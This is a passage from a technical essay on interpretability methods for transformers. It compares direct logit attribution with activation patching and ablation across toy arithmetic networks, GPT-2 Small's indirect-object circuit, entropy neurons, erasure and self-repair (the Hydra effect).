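and in about 90% of pairs the network still gives the receiver's answer. The same stream would result from taking the donor's run, keeping its MLP output, and replacing the other two terms with the receiver's. That swap would change the donor's answer to the receiver's whenever the two differ. In most pairs, then, the starting vector and attention together outweigh the MLP in deciding between the two answers. The starting vector can hardly do this alone, since it encodes only the latest token and its position, and neither reveals the tens digit of the input. Attention must supply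 much of the difference.

The MLP is still necessary, because zeroing its output reduces accuracy at the tens digit to chance. Replacing its output with the output from the paired input, however, usually preserves the answer. In the terms used earlier, the MLP has a high level and a low contrast. It might narrow the answer to a few digits, with attention selecting among them. It might also correct a bias in the starting vector, which raises the logit of the current input token because this network uses the same weights to read tokens in and to score them. Either role would give the MLP a large share of the correct logit and a low flip rate.

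Attention's flip rate of about 50% is harder to interpret, because the MLP reads attention's output. If the MLP recomputes after the patch, the flip rate reflects attention's total effect. Smithline and Mascioli write that they "re-run" the input with the patched output, which suggests the MLP did recompute, but they don't say so. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), on which the add-7 task builds, gives a reason to expect an indirect effect. It reports that separate heads collect information about separate digits, and the MLP combines it into the answer.

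The choice of pairs matters too. The output format suggests that the network receives the earlier digits of the answer as input when it predicts the next one. If so, the ones digit already indicates whether to carry into the tens, since 7, 8 or 9 means no carry and 0 to 6 means a carry. This cue is in the starting vector, so patching attention doesn't change it.

If attention only fetched the tens digit and had no information about the carry, patching it would flip nearly every pair whose inputs have different tens digits and none whose inputs have the same one. Smithline and Mascioli don't say whether they matched the tens digits, so the 50% could reflect information about the carry, the tens digit, or both.

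Any change in the receiver's answer also counts as a flip, so a flip doesn't show whether the patch transferred the donor's answer or disrupted the calculation. If the receiver's answer is 5 and the donor's is 8, a patched run that gives 6 is a flip caused by disruption. Two inputs that need different operations can also have the same answer, since 4 with a carry and 5 without one both give 5, and any flip in such a pair must be a disruption.

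### Controls that would separate the explanations

The following measurements would show how much each of these factors contributes at the tens digit:

| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| DLA on the margin between the two answers, for both inputs | Whether the MLP's 60% share is mostly common to both answers |
| Margin change in the existing patched runs | Whether attention also has the larger effect on a continuous scale |
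| Share of flips that land on the donor's answer | Whether the patch transfers the answer or disrupts it |
| Attention patch with the MLP's output held at its receiver value | How much of attention's effect is direct |
| Pairs with the same tens digit and different carries | Whether attention carries information about the carry |
| Separate patches for attention and the starting vector | How much the previous answer digit contributes |

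Holding the MLP's output fixed is the most informative of these controls for explaining attention's flip rate. If the rate stays near 50%, attention's direct contribution is enough to explain it. If the rate falls towards zero, attention changes the answer mainly through the MLP, and DLA counts that part of attention's influence as the MLP's. Smithline and Mascioli have put checkpoints of their trained networks on Hugging Face, so other researchers could run these controls without repeating all of the training.

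*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses a similar control, patching attention outputs separately from the skip connection, which carries the stream past the attention layer unchanged. The two final groups of three tokens agree on every token before the last one, and the score measures how much of the logit difference the patch recovers. Patching one attention layer recovered only part of the difference, and patching the other as well recovered no more. Patching the skip connection alone recovered 0.469, and patching it together with attention recovered the whole difference. An equivalent experiment on the add-7 network would separate the effect of attention from that of the cue in the previous answer digit.

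*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) freezes part of a network during a patch, a technique borrowed from path patching. Patching the whole state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights, which set how much each position draws from the others, were frozen at their unpatched values, so most of the effect didn't depend on changes in those weights.

### Modular addition

Smithline and Mascioli also trained one-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The input is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. The MLP supplied 88–99% of the correct logit, depending on its design, but removing attention reduced accuracy to 0.88%, or 1 in 113, which is what random guessing would achieve.

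The architecture guarantees this result, because the starting vector at the equals sign is the same for every input and only attention can bring in $a$ and $b$. Without attention, the network gives the same answer to every question, however small attention's direct contribution was. The network with a standard MLP had learned the task in only three of the five seeds by the end of training. The networks with a gated MLP and with an ungated mixture of experts averaged over 99% accuracy, but also fell to 0.88% without attention.

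Smithline and Mascioli report flip rates only for add-7, but we can work out what patching would do here. Suppose a patch inserts the donor's attention output at the equals sign and the MLP recomputes. The starting vector is the same in both runs, so the MLP receives the same input as it did on the donor. The patched run then reproduces the donor's logits, which gives a recovery of exactly 1 and a flip whenever the answers differ. This would hold whether attention's DLA was 12% of the logit, 1% or zero.

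Patching the MLP instead would probably recover nearly as much, because the MLP supplies almost all of the logit. The two recoveries would then add up to nearly 2, whereas in the additive model they add up to 1. A total near 2 would mean that the components work in sequence and that both patches capture the same information.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which introduced the version of the task used here, provides independent evidence for this sequence. Its one-layer networks did not significantly use the skip connection around the MLP, so multiplying the MLP's activations by the later weights gives approximately the full logits. Attention therefore has little direct effect on the logits and acts almost entirely through the MLP.

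Attention can be indispensable here just by bringing the two numbers together, while the MLP has to learn the arithmetic. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks whose attention weights are fixed at one half for both numbers, so attention only averages information from the two positions. In a related test, Smithline and Mascioli froze one component at its random starting values and trained the rest. The network with a standard MLP still reached 100% accuracy when attention was frozen, but only 3.9% when the MLP was frozen.

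### A transformer for elliptic curves

In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to classify elliptic curves as rank 0 or rank 1. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank is the number of independent rational solutions of infinite order. The network's input is 128 numbers derived from counting a curve's solutions in modular arithmetic. Over 50 training runs, accuracy averaged 98.7% on rank-0 curves and 99.5% on rank-1 curves.

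The classifier reads a special token, which starts with the same vector for every curve. As in modular addition, all information about a particular curve must therefore reach that token through attention. But DLA attributed less than 15% of the variance in the output to all the attention heads combined. The second layer's MLP had the largest direct contribution, on average 7.5 times as large as an individual head's.

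Konda computed DLA on the difference between the two class logits and measured how it varied across curves. The low figure for attention therefore can't come from a large contribution that is shared by both answers or stays the same on every input. Either is possible for the MLP in the add-7 network. Attention's figure is probably low because attention acts through the MLPs.

Konda's patching experiment doesn't test this, because it patches positions rather than components. For 200 pairs of curves, Konda replaced the whole residual stream at one position in one layer and measured recovery of the logit difference. In the first layer, the position for the prime 31 had the largest recovery, 0.034, although one head that Konda examined gave it less than 1% of its attention. The position for 11 received about 10% of that head's attention but had a recovery below 0.01. The experiment therefore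 identifies which input numbers matter, and attention weights are a poor guide to them. To compare patching with DLA for the heads, Konda would have to patch each head's output at the special token.

Individual neurons in the second MLP do show a difference between levels and contrasts. Konda identified 20 neurons whose activity separates the two ranks well. Together they add 9.71 to the margin of rank 0 over rank 1 on rank-0 curves, and 1.19 on rank-1 curves. On a rank-1 curve, DLA would therefore show these neurons pushing slightly towards the wrong answer. The difference of 8.52 helps the network tell the two types of curve apart, and the network signals rank 1 mainly by reducing the push towards rank 0.

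Ranking neurons by their output weights alone also picks out the wrong ones. Konda summed the direct contributions of the five neurons with the largest weights and checked whether the total separated the two ranks. The score was between 0.501 and 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Adding a sixth neuron raised it to 0.883. A neuron with a large output weight can affect the answer, but it helps separate the ranks only if its activity differs between them.

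### Networks where the measures agree

With an ungated mixture of experts in place of the standard MLP, the three measures largely agreed on add-7. Attention supplied about 60% of the correct logit, and its patches flipped more predictions than the MLP's even at the hundreds digit. Accuracy was 44.3% without the MLP and 16.8% without attention. Because the task is the same, the original disagreement depends on how a particular network divides the computation between attention and the MLP. The 16.8% is lower than the 32.3% that always guessing the same answer would achieve, so the remaining MLP pushed predictions toward wrong answers, and accuracy after an ablation doesn't measure how much information the remaining component holds.

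DLA and ablation also agree in a transformer trained on Sudoku. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that some attention heads specialise in one row, column or box. In DLA, such a head lowers the logits of digits already present in its region and raises those of missing digits. Mean ablation supported this role. For a head assigned to the central box, the ablation score was 0.94 logits for the target region and −0.11 for a control. The DLA measures the contrast between a digit being present and absent on a continuous scale, which removes two of the differences that complicate the add-7 comparison.

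van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, reached a less favourable conclusion about DLA in a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. They concluded that DLA mainly picks up features that correlate with the output rather than cause it, and that mean ablation scored by accuracy was the most reliable way to find working circuits. Their circuits are in the encoder, the part of the network that processes the data before a separate decoder writes the formula. An encoder component can affect the output only through the decoder, so it has no direct effect for DLA to measure. Their result is therefore a reason not to use DLA to search for circuits in an encoder, but weak evidence against using it on components that write directly to the final stream.

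## Components that act through later layers

A component can have almost no direct logit attribution (DLA) and still determine a model's answer if its output changes what later components add to the logits. In the modular addition networks, attention acted this way through a single MLP. In a large language model with dozens of layers, an early component can act through many later ones.

### A head that redirects a later head

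Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and let the margin be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose a late attention head N copies names. It adds 4 to the margin if all its attention is on "Mary", −4 if all of it is on "John", and a weighted average if it splits its attention. With a share $p$ of its attention on "Mary", its contribution is

$$g_N = 4p - 4(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

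where $d$ is N's attention score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

An earlier head E writes a vector at the final position. N uses this vector to compute its query, which determines where N attends. E's vector makes $d$ equal to +2 on the receiver prompt and −2 on the donor prompt, where Mary gives the drink to John. Both vectors are orthogonal to the readout direction for the margin, so E adds exactly 0 to the margin on either prompt. The rest of the model adds 1 on the receiver prompt.

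| Run on the receiver | E's direct contribution | N's attention to "Mary" | N's direct contribution | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 88% | +3.05 | 4.05 |
| E patched from the donor | 0 | 12% | −3.05 | −2.05 |
| E set to zero | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |

Patching E reverses the answer, although its DLA is zero. Measuring the margin instead of the correct logit doesn't reveal E's effect, and neither does subtracting E's DLA on one input from its DLA on the other, because both values are zero. DLA attributes all 3.05 points to N.

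Patching N's output from the donor would also take the margin to −2.05, so patching gives E and N equal scores. It doesn't show which one writes the name and which one determines the name to be written.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this arrangement in GPT-2 Small. The task, indirect object identification, uses sentences like the one above, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The lower figure may come from a stricter criterion, such as requiring the right name to outscore every other token, or from different prompts.

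Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching. Their donor sentences replaced the names with three unrelated ones. To find heads that affect the logits directly, they set one head's output at the final position to its donor value, kept every other head at its receiver output, and let the MLPs and normalisation recompute. Their "direct" effect therefore includes influence through later MLPs, which is indirect under the definition used here.

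Three late-layer heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, made large positive contributions to the margin (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). Wang and colleagues call them name movers because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. On average, 59% of their attention was on the right name. The researchers also projected these heads' outputs onto the output weights for each name, which is DLA without the final normalisation. A head's attention to a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how much it wrote in that name's direction. DLA and direct path patching therefore gave consistent results for these heads.

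Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had large negative effects. These heads, called negative name movers, attend to names in the same way as the name movers but lower the names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the prediction less confident, which would reduce the training loss when the model is wrong.

The name movers' direct effects don't explain why they attend to "Mary" instead of "John", so the researchers ran path patching again with the name movers' queries as the target. Four heads had especially large effects: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They attend mainly to the second "John" and write a signal at the final position that reduces the name movers' attention to the first one. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the second clause. They correspond to E in the example above.

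Ordinary activation patching shows how much the four heads matter. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four with their outputs on sentences where the two names had swapped roles, and the average margin went from 3.55 to −3.16. If the model is equally confident on the swapped sentences, the margin there is about −3.55, so patching recovers roughly 95% of the difference. The heads' signal has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and its position. Reversing only the position lowered the margin to −0.99, while reversing only the identity lowered it to 1.77.

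The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where they act | Direct contribution to the final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | None, since they act at an earlier position |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | None, for the same reason |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | None, for the same reason |
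| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The final position | Small |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The final position | Large and positive |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The final position | Large and negative |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | The final position | Small until the name movers are gone |

The duplicate token and induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared, and the previous token heads supply information that the induction heads need. Patching the duplicate token and induction heads with a reversed position signal lowered the margin at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. A researcher who used only DLA at the final position would miss all nine of these earlier heads and probably rank the S-inhibition heads low.

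Another experiment tested the circuit alone by mean-ablating every head outside it. Also removing the three name movers left a margin of 2.11, while removing the four S-inhibition heads instead left only 0.24. The circuit therefore depends more on the S-inhibition heads, which choose the name, than on the three name movers, which contribute most to its logit, partly because other heads can also copy names.

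Wang and colleagues reasoned from the circuit that if the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the right name should confuse it. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before John gave the drink. The margin fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. This supports the indirect part of the explanation without patching, although the researchers note that people could have thought of such a simple test without the circuit.

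### Backup name movers

Mean-ablating all three name movers in the full model reduced the margin by only 5%. When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching after this ablation, heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. The direct effects of the negative name movers also became less negative, and that of head 10.7 turned positive. This is an early example of self-repair, where later parts of a model make up for an ablated component.

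The researchers labelled eight heads as backups because each had a direct effect above 2% after the ablation, a cutoff they called arbitrary, and belonged to no other class. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John". The S-inhibition heads also had some positive direct effect after the ablation, so a head can both redirect later heads and affect the answer directly.

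Both methods can miss backup heads. On an ordinary run, the name movers account for most of the logit difference, so DLA gives backup heads low scores, and patching one backup head alone may have little effect. Wang and colleagues found them only by ablating the name movers first.

The published circuit is probably still incomplete, even though it reproduces 87% of the full model's margin. The researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see if the margins stayed close. A search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two margins differ by as much as 3.09. Components outside the circuit can therefore affect the margin substantially when certain heads inside it are missing.

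### In-context fixation in Pythia-1B

Name movers and S-inhibition heads have clearly different functions. The evidence is less complete in *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), which studies how language models use examples in a prompt. Liu gave models eight short, labeled descriptions of animals, followed by a description of a dog to classify. When all eight labels were "cat", Pythia-1B never ranked "dog" above "cat". When the labels were balanced, it ranked "dog" higher 56% of the time.

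Liu used DLA on the margin between "cat" and "dog" to find heads that promote the wrong answer. The top two were head 5 of layer 10 (+0.80) and head 2 of layer 11 (+0.75). Liu then patched whole attention layers one at a time. Each patch copied a layer's attention output at the final token from a prompt with balanced labels into a prompt with the same question but only "cat" labels. Layer 7 had the largest effect, recovering 47.8% of the gap in the probability of "dog". Layer 11 recovered 42.4% and layer 10 recovered 25.9%, while the other 13 layers each recovered less than 11%.

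The highest DLA scores are therefore in layers 10 and 11, while patching has the largest effect at layer 7. These results are compatible because each DLA score is for a single head, while patching a layer changes eight heads at once and also changes what later layers compute from their output. Layer 7 could supply the information that heads in layers 10 and 11 turn into a label, much as the S-inhibition heads supply information to the name movers. Its DLA could then be small even if its total effect were the largest.

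Liu doesn't test that sequence directly. Path patching between the top two DLA heads showed only 1.6% mediation, which suggests that they act in parallel but doesn't show whether either depends on layer 7. Patching the path from layer 7 to those heads would settle the question. The ranking of the layers is also less certain than the figures suggest. Layer 7 leads layer 11 by only about five points, while the recovery from patching layers 7, 10 and 11 together differed by about 15 points between experiments. It was 98.4% in the main experiment and 113.5% when Liu compared all possible sets of three layers.

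The two methods agree better when both score individual heads. Head 5 of layer 10 ranks first by both, although patching it alone recovers only 16.7% of the gap. Head 2 of layer 11 ranks second by DLA, but no head from layer 11 is in the top eight by patching, even though patching the whole layer recovers 42.4% of the gap. Comparing a head's DLA with a layer's recovery therefore exaggerates the disagreement, but the methods still rank some heads differently.

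The top four heads are in layers 7, 8 and 10, and patching them together recovered 87.6%. No head recovered more than 16.7% alone, so if their contributions were independent, the total would be at most 66.8%. The heads must reinforce each other in some way, at least on the probability scale.

In the attention example, suppose three early heads each raise N's score difference $d$ by 2, so $d$ is 6, and each would lower it by 2 on the donor. Patching one head reduces $d$ to 2, and N still puts 88% of its attention on "Mary". Patching a second head reduces $d$ to −2, and most of N's attention moves to "John". The first patch covers 12% of the gap in N's contribution, but the two together cover 88%. A ranking based on patching one head at a time would therefore make each head look unimportant.

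Scoring by probability can produce a similar pattern even if the heads don't interact. The average probability of "dog" was 0.048 on the misleading prompts and 0.443 on the balanced ones. Starting from 0.048, a patch that closes half of the gap in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "dog" to the probability of everything else) closes only 30% of the gap in probability. Liu's results don't distinguish between these two explanations, but the margin change for each patch would help to do so.

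Setting the top DLA heads to zero didn't reduce fixation. The probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy on the balanced prompts also fell. Liu concludes that the heads promote labels in general and that redundant pathways make up for their absence. The first conclusion follows more directly than the second, because a patch can have a larger effect than an ablation without any redundancy, as in the single-carrier version of Khemais's construction.

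Llama-3.2-1B showed the same behaviour, but the effect was spread over more layers. Its best single layer recovered 6.7% of the gap, while its top five layers together recovered 89.2%.

### When patching removes the conflict under study

The total effect can mislead a researcher who wants to know which components write the final preference. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose DLA over activation patching for this reason. They studied prompts in which one example contradicts the others. In one task, a question mark stands for an unknown arithmetic operation. Three examples might fit addition, such as 8 ? 6 = 14, while a fourth fits subtraction, such as 7 ? 2 = 5. Across four models and two tasks, a single contradictory example reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average.

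Jiao and colleagues propose that models handle the conflict in two stages. Heads in early and middle layers take in the conflicting evidence, and heads in late layers settle on a rule. They wanted to find late heads that give in too easily to the bad example, which they call susceptible heads. For each head, they compared its direct contribution to the correct rule over the corrupted one in two contexts:

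$$\text{susceptibility} = \text{DLA}_{\text{clean}} - \text{DLA}_{\text{one bad example}}.$$

One argument against patching is that replacing an early head's output with its value from a clean prompt removes the conflict before the late heads receive it. The model then answers correctly because there is nothing left to resolve. Patching would give the early head a high score, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it resolves conflicts. Direct logit attribution leaves the conflict in place and measures what each head contributes under it.

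This is a sound objection to treating total effects as evidence of a specific role. In the attention example, patching gives the same score to the head that chooses a name and the head that copies it. But the choice here is between direct and total effects, and the objection doesn't apply to patching that measures direct effects. Patching only a head's direct path to the output leaves the conflict in place for all the other heads and gives the susceptibility score, apart from differences in the final normalisation.

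DLA also doesn't isolate the heads that resolve the conflict. A late head that copies whatever earlier heads supply will show a large drop in DLA when that information changes, even if it resolves nothing. Consistent with this, Jiao and colleagues found that masking the early heads most vulnerable to bad examples lowered the susceptibility scores of the top late heads more than masking random heads did. A late head's score therefore partly reflects what earlier heads do.

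DLA will miss a head that resolves the conflict by changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads do much the same thing for names. They determine which of two names the model predicts, but other heads write that name to the output.

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that DLA doesn't guarantee causal influence, so they also masked the susceptible heads and measured performance on prompts with a bad example. In Qwen3-0.6B, masking five of them improved performance by 10.33%. The gains in the other three models were between 0.93% and 4.34%, and several were no larger than their reported uncertainty. Masking random heads made performance worse in every model, which is evidence that the selected heads matter.

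But masking the early, vulnerable heads also helped, by up to 11.12%. The experiment supports a causal role for both groups, but it doesn't show that one creates the conflict and the other resolves it. Also, the DLA scores are for the token that names the rule, while the performance tests score an answer the model gives after writing out its reasoning.

A stronger test would patch a susceptible head's direct path and its paths through later heads separately, while keeping the early heads' outputs at their values from the corrupted prompt. If the direct path accounted for most of the effect, direct logit attribution would be a good way to find these heads. To test whether a head resolves the conflict or just passes on the result, researchers would also need to control its input from earlier layers.

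### Neurons that act through the final scale

Even a component in the last layer can have an effect that DLA misses, because the final normalisation comes after it. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but write almost nothing to the logits. They call these entropy neurons because the neurons change the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens.

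The neurons write in directions that have almost no effect on any logit through the output weights. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions are like this. A vector along these directions still makes the stream longer, so the normalisation divides the whole stream by a larger number.

For example, suppose the rest of the stream has length 8 and the readout for the margin gives 20 before normalisation, so the margin is 20/8, or 2.5. An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 6 at right angles to both the rest of the stream and the readout direction. The stream's length rises to 10, and the margin falls to 2. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the top one falls from 92% to 88%. The neuron's DLA is zero because DLA holds the normalisation scale fixed.

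Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by setting neurons to their average activation, once with the final scale frozen and once with it free to change. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing the scale made no significant difference to the effect on the model's loss (the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability). For six entropy neurons, freezing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. About 80% of the effect of entropy neurons depended on the scale in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% did in Pythia and Gemma models.

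These neurons rarely change the model's top prediction. Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons in Llama 2 7B across 4,000 tokens and found a group whose ablation clearly changed the entropy but had little effect on which token ranked first. Llama's final normalisation adds no constant, so changing the scale multiplies every logit by the same positive number and can't alter their order. Any change in the top token must come from the small amount that the neurons write directly to the logits. GPT-2's final normalisation does add a constant, which can favour some tokens over others, so a change of scale could swap the order of two tokens with nearly equal logits.

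For an entropy neuron, DLA and the flip rate can both be near zero even when patching it changes the loss, the entropy and the margin. A researcher who scored patches only by flips would find no disagreement with DLA, because both measurements would miss the effect.

Stolfo and colleagues ran an experiment similar to activation patching. They repeated a 100-token passage, which made GPT-2 Small much more confident the second time. During the repeat, they capped one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first occurrence. The entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

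The neuron depends on earlier components. Making an induction head in layer 5 attend only to the first token substantially reduced the neuron's activation, and doing the same to two more induction heads reduced it further. These heads help the model continue the repeated passage, but they also activate the neuron, which makes the model less confident in the continuation. DLA on the heads leaves out this second effect because it passes through the neuron and then the final scale.

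## Components whose direct contribution is erased or replaced

A component's indirect effect can cancel its direct effect. The component then has a large DLA, but removing or patching it barely changes the output. Erasure and self-repair can both cause this. In erasure, a later component subtracts what an earlier one wrote, so the contribution never reaches the logits. In self-repair, the contribution reaches the logits, but later components replace it when a researcher removes it.

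*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes both with a toy model. Let $x$ be what a component writes, $f$ what later components add in response, and $y = x + f$ the output. On an ordinary run, $x = u$.

| Mechanism | Output on an ordinary run | Output with $x$ set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: $f = -x$ | $u - u = 0$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |
| Self-repair: $f = 0$ if $x = u$, otherwise $f = u$ | $u + 0 = u$ | $0 + u = u$ |

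In both cases, DLA gives the component a score of $u$, but setting the component's output to zero has no net effect. The two cases differ in the ordinary run, where an eraser already has a DLA of $-u$, while a backup's DLA is zero until someone intervenes.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components might clear old information from the residual stream to make room, because the stream has far fewer dimensions than the components writing to it have in total. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of this erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model built much like GPT-2, with a 512-dimensional stream.

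They measured how much of a vector $b$ is present in another vector $a$ with the projection ratio:

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that $a$ contains all of $b$, and a negative ratio means that $a$ points against $b$. Janiak and colleagues took $b$ to be the output of head 0.2 (head 2 of layer 0) and followed it through the residual stream on 300 samples of training text. The ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the direction opposite to head 0.2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it.

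An attention head computes where to attend separately from what it copies from there. Janiak and colleagues used this separation to test whether the six heads were responding to the early head. They subtracted the early head's output from the input that determines what the six heads copy, and left everything else unchanged. This raised the projection ratio after layer 2 from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the six heads reading the early head's output.

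Next they computed DLA on the margin between the model's top two predictions, at every position in 30 samples. They compared the early head's score with the score of the part of the six heads' output that came from reading the early head's output. The scores had a correlation of −0.70 and a fitted slope of −0.61, so for each logit that the early head appeared to add to the margin, the erasing heads removed about 0.61. This is less than the 90.7% above, but the projection ratio measures erasure along the early head's whole output, while DLA measures only the direction that separates the two tokens.

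DLA still accounts for the margin correctly here, because its sum includes the erasing heads' negative terms. But the early head's term alone overstates that head's net effect. If the early head adds 3 to the margin and the erasing heads contribute −2.7 in response, removing the early head lowers the margin by only 0.3.

Janiak and colleagues also built prompts on which DLA is misleading. They chose four tokens whose output weights line up with what the early head writes: "bottom", "State", "Church" and the double underscore used in Python code. For each token, they wrote a prompt that makes it the model's top prediction, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" for "bottom". On that prompt, DLA gives the early head substantial credit for preferring "bottom" to "top". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length, in 300 random variations, the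 head's DLA hardly changed. The same replacement greatly changed the DLA of the four other heads they tested, which had the highest DLA on the respective prompts.

The head therefore wasn't using the prompt to identify "bottom" as the right word. The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios, because this test alone doesn't show it. A head that always adds the same amount to "bottom" has a high level and no contrast, so it would pass the test whether or not a later component removed its output. A direct measure of the total effect would be the change in the model's final margin when the early head's output is removed and the later heads are recomputed.

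Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging DLA over prompts with different correct answers. That would work well here because a constant push towards "bottom" averages out.

### Corrections between neighbouring layers

One head in a small model is weak evidence of how common erasure is. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, using about 100,000 tokens and seven families of open models. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, was about −0.2. At that value, if both layers write vectors of equal length, the second removes about 20% of what the first wrote.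 GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern.

When Patrawala and colleagues scaled up the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input, the second layer's opposition to it grew almost linearly. When they removed the contribution, the second layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction itself, most often in early layers. The same layer can therefore appear to erase the contribution on an ordinary run and replace it after an ablation.

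The correction also varies by direction. Patrawala and colleagues computed how the second layer responds to small changes in its input and examined the fifty directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly, which account for at least 15% of the variance of its output. The second layer almost fully cancelled changes along many of these directions and amplified changes along others by about half. A layer's DLA could therefore be accurate for one token even if a later layer erases most of its direct contribution to another.

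They didn't measure effects on logits, so it is unknown how much erasure affects DLA in these models. The GPT-2 result doesn't rule out erasure in that model either. In GELU-4L, which has a similar design, the erasing heads were two layers after the component whose output they erased, and a comparison of neighbouring layers would miss that.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues came across self-repair while trying to automate ablation studies. They used a version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The prompts were 1,209 factual statements with the last part missing, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They scored each layer in two ways:

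- The direct measure is DLA on the logit of the model's top token, after subtracting the average logit, with the final normalisation frozen.
- The total measure is the change in the same logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt, over 15 such prompts. This is resample ablation.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also break whatever later layers build on it. The two measures correlated weakly except in the late layers, where they agree because few components are left to respond. Like the components in the previous section, early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them had large total effects.

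McGrath and colleagues recomputed every later layer's direct effect after each ablation to find what compensated for the missing layer. In the examples they show, attention layer 20 contributed much more after an earlier attention layer was ablated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. GPT-2 Small's backup name movers were an earlier case. Wang and colleagues had suggested that these might result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so would favor backup components. But the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

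"The Hydra Effect" found that late MLPs usually lower the logit of the top token. When an attention layer that promotes the token is removed, they lower it less because there is less to erase.

Across all the prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model. Such a layer with a direct effect of 2 would have a total effect of about 0.6. The ablated layer's direct effect best predicted the later layers' response at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variation. Almost all of the response there came from the MLPs. Much of the apparent repair at layer 23 is therefore a weakening of an opposing effect that the later MLPs already had before the ablation.

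### Single heads and ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary training text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as the part of the logit change that the head's own direct effect doesn't explain:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

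If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In Pythia-1B, over a million tokens, many heads fit this pattern, with an average logit drop smaller than their direct effect. Some of these heads were in the last layer. Attention and MLPs run in parallel in this model, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head.

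The normalisation can do the repairing by itself. Let $z$ be the original logit, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ the numbers that the normalisation divides by before and after the ablation. If every other component keeps its output, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) z + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

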